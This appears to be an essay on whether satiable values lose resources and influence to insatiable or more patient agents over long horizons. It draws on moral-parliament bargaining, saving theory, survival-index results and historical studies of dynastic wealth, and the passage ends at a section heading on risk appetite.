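MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that if 1 in N people has altruistic preferences when the major bargains over resources take place, altruists would make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If N is 1,000, altruists would be one in a thousand of all people and one in a hundred of those with roughly linear preferences. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about one person in ten has linear preferences of some kind.

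Hardly anyone today has ambitions on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists, which would make altruists a large share of the linear group. But wealth and further reflection could lead many other people to linear values, and most of those values might be selfish or ideological. The factor of ten is a guess about how far these effects offset each other, and nobody has the data to determine it. The factor matters because people with satiable values might need only a small part of the universe. Altruists would then compete for the rest mainly with people who hold other linear values, so a tenfold higher share of the linear group would help them a lot.

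### A parliament inside one person

Someone may also be torn between satiable and insatiable values because they don't know which are right. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* gives the example of someone who assigns 10% to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. If the majority won every vote, the utilitarian delegates would have no influence. The delegates therefore act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. The utilitarian delegates can then bargain, giving way on other issues to get what matters most to them.

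*Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai, 2018) returned to a 2014 suggestion that the delegates might also trade influence between possible universes. Suppose they don't yet know how large the universe is. It is equally likely to be small or to have a billion times more resources, and the utilitarians are due to control 10% either way. The egoists offer them one more percentage point in the large universe in exchange for all ten of theirs in the small one. The utilitarians accept because almost all the lives they could create are in the large universe, so the deal raises the expected number by nearly 10%.

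The egoists also gain if they value resources logarithmically. Going from 90% to 100% of the small universe raises their utility by about 0.105, while going from 90% to 89% of the large one lowers it by only 0.011. Egoists who wanted as many copies of themselves as possible would reject the trade, because they too would care mostly about the large universe. The trade therefore moves influence over the small universe to the values with the most sharply diminishing returns.

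Suppose the delegates discover that they live in the small universe. Ours may count as one, since it seems small compared with a universe that could support unlimited computation. The utilitarians would have agreed to the trade before they knew this, so perhaps the person should act as if the trade had been made. Someone who still gives total utilitarianism a 10% chance of being right would then act as if that chance were zero, and would stop worrying about wasted stars.

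One reason to accept this is that a parliament that forbids such trades will sometimes choose a plan when all its delegates prefer another, which can leave every theory worse off by its own standards. Some decision theorists also think people should follow whatever policy would have looked best before they learned their circumstances, even when following it now leaves them worse off. A utilitarian who would have accepted the gains in the large universe has little reason to object to the losses in the small one.

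On the other hand, nobody actually made the deal. The utilitarian delegates now know which universe they are in and gain nothing by honoring it, so they have a reason to do so only if they accept that disputed decision theory. The terms are also arbitrary, because they depend on which past state of ignorance we treat as the moment of bargaining and what odds the person would have given then. And a bargain is fair only if both sides would have kept it, but people who found themselves in a large universe might have been unable to make the extra sacrifices their egoistic side had promised. Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may not be persuaded.

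The case for trading is much stronger while the amount of reachable resources is still unknown. Someone could commit today to spending more on themselves if those resources turn out to be limited, and more on others if the resources turn out to be vast. They would then be keeping a real commitment instead of pretending they had made one.

Dai suggests that utilitarians who reject the original trade look for value beyond our universe. If we live in a simulation, our descendants might escape into a much richer universe, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the software or because whoever runs it lets them out. They would use some of this universe's resources to search for a way out. Dai isn't sure whether chasing such remote possibilities is a mistake, and wants our descendants to become much better at philosophy before they try.

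If it were worthwhile to search for ways to create infinite value, a total utilitarian might have steeply diminishing returns to resources in this universe. Forethought observes that people would try the most promising routes first, so each further galaxy used for the search would add less than the one before. But if some route does allow people to create infinite value, a total utilitarian may still want to use every galaxy to create more of it.

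## The argument that satiable agents lose ground

People with satiable values may need only a small part of the universe, but they could lose ground to people who always want more. In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people content to pursue their present values with their present resources must accept that tendencies like theirs will become "a declining fraction of future behavior". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, asks whether good values can compete with "locusts", agents that maximise growth and power for their own sake.

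Hanson's argument is mainly about descendants. A version about wealth runs as follows:

1. A satiable agent stops accumulating at its saturation point.
2. An insatiable agent goes on accumulating.
3. Accumulated resources yield further resources.
4. Values persist in whoever holds the resources.
5. So the share of resources that satiable values control tends to zero.

### Satiable agents as savers

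Premise 1 describes someone who stops earning on reaching the saturation point, but it isn't true by definition. Saturation limits how much an agent can use, and an agent can own much more than it uses.

Suppose two agents each start with 100 units and earn 5% a year. One spends nothing. The other is satiable and spends 1 unit at the end of every year, however rich it becomes. Spending 1 unit a year forever takes a fund of 20 units, because 5% of 20 is 1. The satiable agent's other 80 units can grow untouched, so after t years it has 20 + 80 × 1.05ᵗ units, while its rival has 100 × 1.05ᵗ. Dividing the first by the second gives

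0.8 + 0.2/1.05ᵗ,

which falls towards 80% and never drops below it. The satiable agent's share of their joint wealth goes from 50% to 44% and stays there.

Now suppose the agent instead spends 1% of its wealth at the end of every year. After t years, its wealth is 0.99ᵗ times the rival's, whatever rate of return they both earn. This ratio halves every 69 years and falls to 0.66% after 500 years.

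| Years | Rival that spends nothing | Agent that spends 1 unit a year | Agent that spends 1% of wealth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 10,540 (80%) | 4,813 (37%) |
| 500 | 3.9 trillion | 3.1 trillion (80%) | 26 billion (0.66%) |

The two agents spend the same amount in the first year. After a century, the first agent's annual spending of 1 unit is less than 0.01% of its wealth, so its wealth grows at almost the same rate as the rival's. An agent's relative wealth falls towards zero only if the gap in growth rates doesn't close fast enough. Satiation closes the gap because a satiable agent saves a growing fraction of its income as it gets richer.

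This only works for agents that start above their saturation point. With starting wealth W and saturation point s (here 20 units), the satiable agent ends up with a fraction 1 − s/W of the wealth of a rival that started with the same amount. If W is 1,000, that is 98%. If W is 20, it is zero, because the agent has to spend all its returns and its wealth never grows. The family in the example of the two owners was in this position, which is why its share collapsed. An agent that starts with 19 units has to spend some of its capital each year and runs out within 62 years.

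The agent's wants must also stay fixed. If its spending starts at 1 unit but rises by 3% a year, it needs a fund of 1/(0.05 − 0.03) = 50 units and ends up with half of the rival's wealth. At 4% a year, it needs all 100 units, and its wealth relative to the rival's goes to zero. People whose idea of enough rises almost as fast as their wealth are therefore in much more danger of losing ground than people who are truly satiable.

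### Accumulation, returns and heirs

Premise 2 is that insatiable agents keep accumulating resources. They have a motive to do so, since they can always use more. But resources they use often can't be reinvested. Someone who wants as many shrines as possible, and wants them now, will have little left to invest, so the premise depends heavily on how patient the agents are.

The argument also works with a weaker premise, that at least one agent keeps growing faster than the rest. Carlsmith observes that competition rewards power, so an agent may become more likely to win each time it sacrifices goodness for power. Even a very small power maximiser could matter eventually. If it starts with a billionth of everyone else's wealth, and their wealth shrinks relative to its own by 1% a year, it catches up in about 2,060 years.

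Resources are less certain to keep yielding further resources over such periods. Capital has usually earned a positive return, but a 5% return after inflation can't last. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) calculate in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* that one dollar invested at that rate at the birth of Christ would by 1997 have bought a sphere of gold larger than the Earth's orbit around the sun.

Returns also tend to fall as capital accumulates. If owners add machines faster than the workforce grows, each machine has fewer workers to run it and earns less. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that inequality from capital accumulation alone has corrected itself in the past, but that advanced AI and robotics will probably stop this self-correction. If machines can do all the work, owners can keep adding them without running short of workers.

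Matter and energy would still be finite. Suppose returns in the example drop to zero after a century. The satiable agent's 10,540 units then last another 10,540 years, while a rival that still spends nothing keeps all its wealth. Fixed spending therefore does almost no harm during growth but can use up a fixed stock afterwards. However, a rival that never spends anything gets nothing it wants, unless it wants wealth for its own sake.

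For human families, I think the weakest premise is that values persist in whoever holds the resources.

 

Ward, Buckles and Price (2025) found in *Like Great-Grandparent, Like Great-Grandchild* that family status in the United States persists across four generations, but status is not the same as values. John Jacob Astor built one of the greatest American fortunes of the 19th century. Arnott and colleagues describe the tenth and eleventh generations of heirs living in shabby apartments on the family's Rokeby estate, with occupations that include organic farming and puppet making.

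Such drift can hurt insatiable values as much as satiable ones, since a founder who always wants more may leave everything to children who think they have enough. AI systems might avoid the problem by copying their goals exactly into their successors. Hanson expects selection to overcome drift in any case, and predicts that our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will come to value having more descendants for its own sake. Even if a world government controlled reproduction, he argues, selection would continue, because the people best at winning the government's approval would have the most descendants. He sees only one escape, a government strong enough to nearly halt evolution, and he fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot.

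### What becomes of the surplus

The satiable agent in the example kept up with its rival because it reinvested its 80 surplus units for centuries. Those units were useless by its own standards, so it might easily have done something else with them.

The agent might have given the rest away. It would then keep 20 units forever, and its share would go to zero. The effect on its values depends on who receives the gift. If the recipients share those values and invest the money, agents with those values control as much as before. If the money goes to strangers with other aims, agents with the giver's values no longer control it, although the gift may still serve those values well if the giver wanted to help strangers.

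An agent also falls far behind if it leaves its surplus idle. If it invests 20 units, lives on the return and keeps the other 80 in a vault, it still has 100 units after a century, which is 0.76% of the rival's wealth. If it had invested everything and spent 1% of its wealth a year, it would have ended with 37%.

Careless investment has much the same effect as proportional spending, and someone who has no use for more money has little reason to guard against it. Earning 4% instead of 5% leaves an agent with 0.84% of its rival's wealth after 500 years. Larger gaps are common among ordinary investors. Arnott and colleagues cite a study in which investors in US mutual funds earned 2.8 percentage points a year less than the funds themselves, largely because they bought past winners and sold recent losers.

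A satiable agent may also stop earning early, which leaves it with a smaller surplus or none. If it retires with 100 units while its rival works on and earns another 100, it ends up with 40% of the rival's wealth instead of 80%. If it stops earning at 20 units, it has no surplus to invest, and premise 1 is true of it after all.

### How large fortunes decay

Most very rich people don't stay at the top for long. In *The Gilded Age and Beyond*, Kalsi and Ward (2025) linked US census records from 1850 to 1940 and used property values and live-in servants as signs of wealth. Within ten years, 72% of the top 1% had dropped out of it. Only 7% of the grandchildren of men in the top 1% were in it themselves, though that is seven times the average rate. Errors in the old records may exaggerate the turnover, but Kalsi and Ward point to much better data from Norway, where only 17% of the top 1% were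 still in it decades later.

Arnott and colleagues followed the ten richest American families on lists from 1918, 1930, 1957 and 1968. Relative to GDP per head, their fortunes halved every 8 to 13 years. Families tend to enter such lists when their fortunes are near a peak, so we should expect some decline even if they make no mistakes.

The same study looked at the 297 families on the first Forbes 400 list, from 1982. Only 69 were still represented on the list in 2014. The average fortune, including estimates for families that dropped out, grew about sixfold. Consumer prices rose about 2.5-fold, so the families became richer on average. But a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds would have grown 28-fold without taxes or withdrawals, leaving them with about five times as much as they had.

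Arnott and colleagues list ten causes of decay, including taxes, fees, bad investments, charity, lawsuits, division among heirs and spending. If each takes 1% a year, a 5% return becomes a 5% loss, and the fortune halves every 14 years. In *The Missing Billionaires*, Haghani and White (2023) put more weight on a family's own decisions. They calculate that if the heirs of the railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt had held a diversified portfolio of US companies, paid their taxes and spent 2% a year, each living descendant would have more than $5 billion. Instead, the family had largely dissipated the fortune within 70 years of his death. The foreword attributes the loss to concentrated investments and a failure to adjust spending to risk.

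Dividing a fortune among heirs and paying inheritance taxes are heavy burdens even for careful families. According to *Addendum to Fertility Inheritance and Concentration of Wealth* (2025), a family that spends 4% of its fortune a year, leaving 3% for growth, would need 43 years to leave each of two children a fortune as large as the original. A family that spends 1% would need 22 years. A study by UBS and PwC, described in Financial Advisor's *Most Billionaires Can't Stay That Rich After 20 Years, UBS Says*, found that 163 of the 289 billionaires of 1995 had dropped below $1 billion by 2014. In its rough breakdown of causes, business failures and other problems accounted for 73 of them, death and taxes for 66, and division among relatives for 24.

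We can't tell from these studies how satiable owners fare against insatiable ones, because rich lists don't record what people want. Taxes and fees fall on both kinds of owner. Dividing a fortune among ten heirs removes a name from the list, but if the heirs share the founder's values, people with those values still control the same total. Spending, giving and careless investment are more closely connected with how much an owner wants, but nobody has separated their effects from those of the other causes.

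Old fortunes also lose ground because other people make new ones. Families absent from the 1982 Forbes 400 held 61% of the wealth on the 2014 list, and Zheng (2021) reports that newly wealthy households replace about a tenth of the list each year. Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, attributes more than half of the rise in top US wealth shares since 1983 to this kind of displacement. A family that invests prudently but never builds another business can fall down the list even if its wealth doesn't shrink.

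Some fortunes do last. Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017), in *The enduring importance of family wealth*, studied everyone on the Forbes 400 between 1982 and 2013 and found that heirs were about 40% less likely to drop off than self-made members, other things being equal, though more likely to slip down the ranking. Korom and colleagues suggest that professional managers, tax avoidance and continued control of family companies protect old fortunes, but they can't confirm this with their data. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, found that the rankings of the top families have also become more stable. The correlation between a family's rank in one year and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010.

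Law and custom strongly affect how long families keep their fortunes. *American Heritage* notes that the Howards, the English family that holds the dukedom of Norfolk, have stayed very rich for over five centuries, and credits primogeniture, the practice of leaving everything to the eldest son. Kopczuk and Saez (2004), in *Top Wealth Shares in the United States*, suggest that progressive income and estate taxes made it much harder for the rich to maintain their fortunes during the 20th century.

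Past decay may therefore be a poor guide to a world with different institutions and technology. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell argues that dynasties and inheritance will become far more important after full automation. If nobody can earn a fortune by working, fewer newcomers will displace the heirs to old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to eventually control all the galaxies.

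### Relative and absolute loss

An agent suffers a relative loss when its share of all resources falls, and an absolute loss when it has fewer resources than before. After 500 years, the agent that spends 1% of its wealth a year has lost more than 99% of its share, but it is about 260 million times richer than when it started. If its saturation point is still 20 units, it remains fully satisfied.

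An absolute loss needn't matter either, as long as the agent stays above its saturation point. The Rockefeller fortune fell from nearly two million times US GDP per head in 1918 to 51,000 times in 2014. By then David Rockefeller was the only family member still on the Forbes list, with about $3 billion, far more than most people say they would want for their ideal life.

A relative loss of wealth can by itself harm an agent that is bidding for something in fixed supply. Suppose the agent that spends 1% a year and its rival both want land, and each bids the same fraction of its wealth. They will get land in proportion to their wealth, so after 500 years the poorer agent can afford only 0.65% of it, even though its absolute wealth has grown enormously. If it needs a tenth of the land to satisfy its values, it has fallen below its saturation point.

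Prices for the very rich show a milder version of this. Korom and colleagues report that the combined wealth of the Forbes 400 grew almost eightfold between the early 1980s and 2013 after adjusting for consumer prices, but only 3.6-fold after adjusting for an index of luxury prices that includes goods such as caviar. Part of the difference probably comes from rich people bidding against one another for things that are hard to produce in larger quantities.

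Political power can make even a small relative loss decisive. If votes are proportional to wealth, the satiable agent with 80% of its rival's wealth has 44% of the votes and, with no other voters to ally with, loses every majority vote against its rival. The rival could then vote to tax away the satiable agent's wealth, or take it by superior force, so an agent that had only fallen behind could lose everything it has.

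## Patience and saving as what long-run competition rewards

The satiable agent in the example kept 80% of its rival's wealth by spending exactly 1 unit a year, however rich it became, but nothing in the example explained why it would choose to. Economists usually start from what agents want, work out how much each would save, and then ask who ends up with the wealth. In most of their models, patient agents become rich. Satiable wants are a handicap, as impatience is, but mainly while the economy is growing. Agents who fall behind because their wants are satiable also lose much less by their own standards than impatient agents do.

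### Saving towards bliss

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyment the same weight as present enjoyment because he thought discounting it was "ethically indefensible". He called the highest rate of enjoyment that a community can obtain "bliss". More capital may stop raising enjoyment because it no longer raises income, or because people have no use for more income. Ramsey also allowed for enjoyment that approaches a limit without ever reaching it. But he dismissed the idea that wealth could raise enjoyment without limit, so everyone in his theory has bounded utility.

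Ramsey's rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the benefit of spending an extra pound, should equal the gap between bliss and present enjoyment. Keynes gave him a simple argument for it. If a family that saves £300 a year saves £1 less, it reaches every later stage of its progress 1/300 of a year late, and so loses 1/300 of the yearly gap between bliss and what it enjoys now. The family is saving the right amount when that loss equals the benefit of spending the pound.

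Ramsey illustrated the rule with made-up utilities for a family that earns £500 a year. Spending £200 a year has a utility of 3, and bliss, which requires £5,000 a year, has a utility of 8. At £200, spending an extra pound adds about 1/60 to utility. The gap between the two utilities is 5, and the £300 left over times 1/60 is also 5, so the family should save £300 and live on £200.

As Ramsey noted, hardly anyone would normally suggest saving that much. The family is satiable but still saves 60% of its income, because it cares about each year it will spend in bliss as much as this one. Once it reaches bliss, the gap is zero and it has no reason to save any more. Ramsey thought his most serious omission was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy people's savings.

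### How fast spending should grow

Suppose an agent earns a return r on its savings and discounts later satisfaction at a rate of d a year, so that a patient agent has a low d. If it spends one unit less this year, it can spend 1 + r units more next year. Under the best plan it can't gain by moving spending in either direction, which means that the worth of an extra unit must fall at the rate r − d. Let θ be the value's curvature, measured as the percentage by which the worth of an extra unit falls when spending rises by 1%. Spending must then grow at the rate

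g = (r − d)/θ.

If r and θ are constant, the agent spends the fraction r − g of its wealth each year, and its wealth also grows at the rate g. The table shows what happens to 100 units at a return of 5%, with continuous compounding.

| Discount rate | Curvature | Growth per year | Wealth spent per year | Wealth after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (logarithmic) | 4% | 1% | 5,460 |
| 1% | 4 | 1% | 4% | 272 |
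| 0% | 4 | 1.25% | 3.75% | 349 |
| 4% | 1 | 1% | 4% | 272 |
| 6% | 1 | −1% | 6% | 37 |

The first two agents are equally patient, but after a century the logarithmic agent is twenty times richer than the one with high curvature. The high-curvature agent knows that it will be richer later and will have little use for an extra unit then, so it spends more now. It initially spends four times as much as the logarithmic agent, and it continues to spend more for 46 years. The third row shows that making it perfectly patient barely helps. The second and fourth agents behave identically, so nobody could tell from their saving which one is impatient and which one has steeply diminishing returns.

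For a linear value, θ is zero and the formula breaks down. As long as the return exceeds the discount rate, an agent with a linear value always does better by waiting another year, so it never spends anything. Its saving does it no good unless it faces a deadline or returns fall.

The curvature of satiable values rises with spending. One example is the value 1 − e^(−x), where x is yearly spending. At a 5% return and a 1% discount rate, the best plan is to raise spending by 0.04 units every year, instead of by a fixed percentage. An agent that starts with 100 units spends 4.2 of its first 5 units of returns and saves 0.8. After a century it has 180 units, about 3% of what the logarithmic agent has, and its degree of satisfaction has risen from 98.5% to 99.97%.

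This agent ends up with much less wealth than the one that spent 1 unit a year, although both are satiable. It spends its returns even though doing so benefits it very little, because a tiny improvement is better than none. An agent with a true saturation point doesn't have even that reason to spend its surplus, so its wants alone don't determine its future share.

### The thrifty and everyone else

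Returns usually fall when everyone saves. At the end of his paper, Ramsey considered a country whose families live forever and discount the future at different rates. Every family can reach bliss with some finite income, and none can survive below a subsistence income. In equilibrium, families with discount rates below the interest rate must have reached bliss, or they would still be increasing their spending. Families with discount rates above the interest rate must be at subsistence, or they would still be cutting back. Society ends up with two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

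Suppose a country has 100 families and produces 1,000 units a year, and each family needs 46 units a year for bliss and 6 for subsistence. Ten families then live in bliss and ninety at subsistence, though all have the same satiable wants and differ only in patience. The ten don't have to be equally patient. Each stops accumulating when it has enough, so families a little less patient than the most patient one can also reach bliss.

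That room disappears if extra consumption is always worth something. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker 1980) formalizes Ramsey's idea in a model where the most patient household ends up with all the capital. A household that owns capital keeps its spending constant only if the return equals its discount rate. Suppose two households have discount rates of 1% and 2%, and capital initially returns 5%. Both save, which lowers the return. When it drops below 2%, the less patient household starts to sell its capital, and the other keeps buying until the return reaches 1%. A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point would lead to the same result more slowly.

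Curvature affects how quickly the households reach the final state, but not which of them ends up owning the capital. In that state nobody's spending is growing, so the rule gives r = d for the owner of the capital, whatever θ is.

The falling return can hurt a satiable household that never wanted to compete. At a 5% return, a household with 20 units of wealth earns 1 unit a year, just enough to cover spending at its saturation point. If more patient households push the return down to 1%, the same wealth earns only 0.2 units a year, and the household would need 100 units to stay at its saturation point.

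How badly the less patient households fare depends on how much they can borrow. In Becker's model, households can't borrow against future wages, so even the most impatient keep what they earn. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that under such limits the most patient household owns the entire capital stock after a finite time. Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015), in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, let households borrow against their wages for the next N periods. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and is owed all the debt, and every other household has borrowed as much as it can.

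Total consumption in that steady state is the same for every N, but impatient households get less of it as N rises. At an interest rate of 1% per period, a household that has pledged its next 10 periods of wages has about 90% of its wage left after paying interest. With 100 periods pledged it has 37%, and with 500 it has 0.7%. As N grows without limit, the most patient household's consumption approaches the total. Laws that limit how much future income people can pledge would therefore matter a great deal to impatient agents in a very long competition.

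The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that a similar split occurs if the interest rate stays fixed. Households with discount rates above the interest rate fall towards zero or subsistence, while the wealth of those with lower discount rates grows without limit. Several households can then keep getting richer, and differences in curvature determine whose wealth grows fastest.

### The survival index

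Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combined patience, curvature and the accuracy of beliefs in a single number. Total output in Yan's model grows at an average rate μ with random ups and downs of size σ, and investors trade with one another. Some of them are wrong about μ. Each investor has a survival index, and only the one with the lowest index survives in the long run, in the sense that everyone else's share of consumption goes to zero. Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, study the same kind of economy and give the formula, which in the notation used here is

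d + θ(μ − σ²/2) + e²/2.

The term in brackets is the typical long-run growth rate, which is a little below the average because growth fluctuates. The error e is the difference between the growth an investor expects and the true average, divided by σ.

The growth rule explains the first two terms. It can be rearranged as r = d + θg, the return an agent needs for its spending to grow as fast as the economy, at rate g. The agent that needs the lowest return saves the most at any given return, and its saving pushes the market return below what the others need. The last term is the penalty for betting on false beliefs.

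Suppose typical growth is 2% a year and σ is 5%. An accurate investor with a 1% discount rate and logarithmic values has an index of 3%. A perfectly patient and accurate investor with a curvature of 4 has an index of 8% and loses to the first. A third investor is like the first but overestimates growth by one percentage point, which raises the index to 5%. This investor loses to the first but beats the second. Yan likewise concludes that even slight differences in preferences can let someone with persistently wrong beliefs dominate the market.

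Investors who lose because of curvature fare very differently from those who lose because of impatience. If two equally patient and accurate investors start with equal spending and trade freely, the worth of an extra unit of spending falls at the same rate for both. If one has a curvature of 1 and the other a curvature of 4, the second's spending grows only tenfold while the first's grows 10,000-fold, because 10⁴ is 10,000. The second investor's share of their joint spending falls from half to 0.1%. But tenfold spending still takes the second investor's value 99.9% of the way from its starting level to its ceiling, because a value with a curvature of 4 has the form 1 − 1/x³, up to scale, where x is spending.

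Now suppose the second investor has logarithmic values and a discount rate of 4%. The market return settles at the first investor's index, 3%, so the second investor's spending shrinks by 1% a year. After 500 years it is below 1% of its original level. This investor suffers an absolute loss, which never stops getting worse under logarithmic values.

Curvature doesn't affect the index when typical growth is zero. Cvitanić and colleagues cite earlier results, including those of the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, that survival doesn't depend on attitudes to risk if total resources stay within fixed bounds. Of the two equally patient investors in the example, the one with higher curvature loses share only while total output grows. The formula implies that this investor gains share if output shrinks, because they save more to avoid scarcity later. A satiable value may therefore be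 a disadvantage during an expansion and an advantage during the long decline of a finite stock of energy.

Yan calls selection on beliefs "excessively slow" in realistic calibrations. With σ at 5%, a logarithmic investor whose estimate of growth is off by 0.2 percentage points loses half of their relative share about every 870 years. That is too slow to matter to a pension fund, but fast compared with the time it would take to settle a galaxy.

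The result also relies on the convenient assumption that a single parameter, θ, determines both how much an investor dislikes risk and how reluctant they are to shift spending from one year to another. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2011) separates the two. In a wide range of plausible settings, an investor with accurate beliefs and one with false beliefs both survive forever, and in other settings, which of them takes over depends on chance. Borovička compares this to an older result in which agents coexist because they discount the future less as they become poorer. If impatient people became more patient whenever they fell behind, they might not lose everything.

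### When resources grow more slowly than any exponential

Exponential growth can't continue for long in space. A civilisation that expands at a constant speed in all directions controls a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it set out. After 300 years, that volume is growing by 1% a year, and the rate keeps falling. It might seem that anyone with a discount rate of 1% would stop expanding at about that point.

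*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains in a note why exponential discounting need not stop an agent from seeking resources in the far future. Discounting makes those resources almost worthless today, but it reduces the present value of what the agent would spend to acquire them by the same factor. If a ship takes 1 unit of resources to launch and brings in 10 units after 20 years, an agent with a 1% discount rate will want to launch it, whether the launch date is next year or 100 million years away.

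The delay between investment and return still matters, however. A ship takes at least 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Even if the galaxy is worth 10²⁰ times the resources invested in the ship, the trip is worthwhile only for agents with discount rates below about 0.002% a year. An agent that discounts at 1% might settle the whole Milky Way in short hops and never leave for Andromeda.

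Patience also becomes much more important relative to curvature over time. Between year 1,000 and year 1,000,000, the volume grows a billionfold. If a logarithmic agent's spending keeps pace, the spending of an equally patient agent with a curvature of 4 grows about 180-fold. If the second agent is instead logarithmic but discounts by just 0.1 percentage points more a year, its spending relative to the first agent's falls by a factor with more than 400 digits.

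### Whether patience favours altruists

In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used a similar idea to argue that the future might be good. He thought many people were wrong to expect competition to strip away altruism until only self-interest is left. His central claim, quoted in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024), was that "what natural selection selects for is patience." Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves both have reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. Christiano argued that selection among agents who plan that far ahead should favour patience and otherwise not depend on what they value.

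On this view, the people today who care about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then. Most selfish wishes concern the next few decades, so they would gradually lose influence. Christiano thought people's long-term wishes were mostly altruistic, so he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

He offered two reasons why history hasn't looked like this. Animals don't plan backwards from distant outcomes, and most human organisations do little better, so the ones that expand tend to be those that like expanding for its own sake. Values also drift, both in families and in institutions. As a foundation hires new staff, for example, its values gradually move back towards those of the people it can hire. Machine intelligence could remove both obstacles if people can build systems that plan well and keep their goals. Those systems would also have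 to arrive before competition has changed what people value, and be efficient enough to compete with rivals that have cruder motives.

Christiano's claim that selection otherwise doesn't favor some values over others is most plausible for agents whose aims lie entirely in the far future. The survival index seems to contradict this claim, since curvature counts against an agent in a growing economy. But curvature slows the growth of an agent's wealth because the agent wants to spend along the way. Someone who cares only about the year 3000 has no reason to spend anything before then, whether their value is linear or satiable, so with safe returns they save everything. With risky returns, curvature still matters because it also affects which gambles an agent will take.

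Many altruists want to relieve today's poverty, so they have good reason to spend now and will lose wealth relative to anyone who waits. The altruists who stand to gain are those who care about people in the distant future roughly as much as people alive now.

Crawford restates the argument in terms of "longtermists", people who care strongly about the far future, and notes that they include fanatics. Crawford models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its rate of spread exceeds the average. If 1% of people are longtermists with roughly Christiano's values who spread at a rate of 1.5 per period, and everyone else spreads at a rate of 1, these longtermists make up 60% of the population after ten periods.

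Crawford then adds a fanatical group that starts at 0.2% and spreads at a rate of 1.8. Longtermists with Christiano's values now peak at about 20% after eight periods and fall to about 1% by the twentieth. The longtermists are still more patient than most people, but the fanatics are just as patient and better at recruiting.

These rates are invented, and Crawford accepts that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever. In another of his examples, several fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 but spread at only 0.8 the rest of the time. The other longtermists spread at a steady 1.5 and can outgrow them all. The outcome therefore depends on which patient group spreads fastest over the long run, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. Careful moral reasoning may appeal to more people in good times, but fanatical movements have often grown quickly in times of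 fear and upheaval.

Crawford's other objection is that people who care about the far future, and know how little they understand it, may hesitate to do anything drastic or irreversible. Someone who thinks only about the next few years doesn't have this worry and may reshape institutions for centuries without meaning to. Crawford's example is the US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Such caution doesn't stop people from compounding their wealth, but it could leave them rich in a world whose rules other people have already set.

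In Forethought's 2025 reply to Christiano's argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people with impartial, altruistic views may save more, and perhaps have more children, because both are ways to help more people eventually. But values that don't discount the future aren't necessarily good, since egoists and misguided ideologues can be patient too. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the possibility that discounting is morally right, in which case selection for patience would favour mistaken values.

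### Why long views have not won yet

Robin Hanson expects competition to favour patience eventually, but thinks it has hardly begun to do so. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he describes history as a competition to control the distant future, though almost every competitor acts on short-term concerns. Animals plan for the length of a chase. It took a lot of cultural selection to get farmers to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring, and modern organisations can reliably manage modest plans for only a few years. He calls the day when the dominant actors start to take a long view "Long View Day" and thinks it could be one of the most important dates in the future.

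The delay may be partly biological. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson observes that each child shares only half of a parent's genes and so gets half as much of the parent's attention. Halving concern with each 30-year generation amounts to a discount rate of about 2.3% a year. Hanson also blames bad incentives. A planner whose five-year plan fails may lose their career, but one whose fifty-year plan is wrong can retire comfortably before anyone finds out.

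Hanson's main evidence in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* that people neglect the future is that financial returns have long been well above growth rates. But returns can be that high even if people don't discount the future. If returns are 5% and spending grows by 2% a year, the rule r = d + θg implies that people with logarithmic values have a discount rate of 3%. People with a curvature of 2.5 could have a discount rate of zero and still require a 5% return, because they expect their descendants to be richer and see less need to save for them. High returns are better evidence for a narrower conclusion, that no very patient investor with low curvature has yet grown large enough to push returns down.

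Hanson welcomes long views because he thinks a future run by patient actors will at least not suffer from neglect. But he also thinks that the further ahead actors plan, the less freedom competition leaves them. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can survive for a year but probably not for decades, and a nation that wants to prosper for a century has to worry about fertility, debt and savings in a way that one facing a two-year crisis does not. Christiano's patient altruists hope to gather resources first and do good later, but Hanson's point suggests that they may keep having to postpone doing good.

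Patient values may also have too little time to outgrow the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this will happen if people soon make the major decisions about the future and those decisions last. Suppose patient altruists hold 1% of all wealth today, and their wealth grows three percentage points faster per year than everyone else's. They would need about 150 years to own half of all wealth. If people divided up the stars in proportion to wealth thirty years from now, the altruists would get 2.4% of them.

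## How appetite for risk can ruin insatiable agents

The patient altruists in the last example are guaranteed their extra three percentage points every year. Real investments can lose money, and agents with linear values will accept gambles that almost always end in ruin.

### Double or nothing

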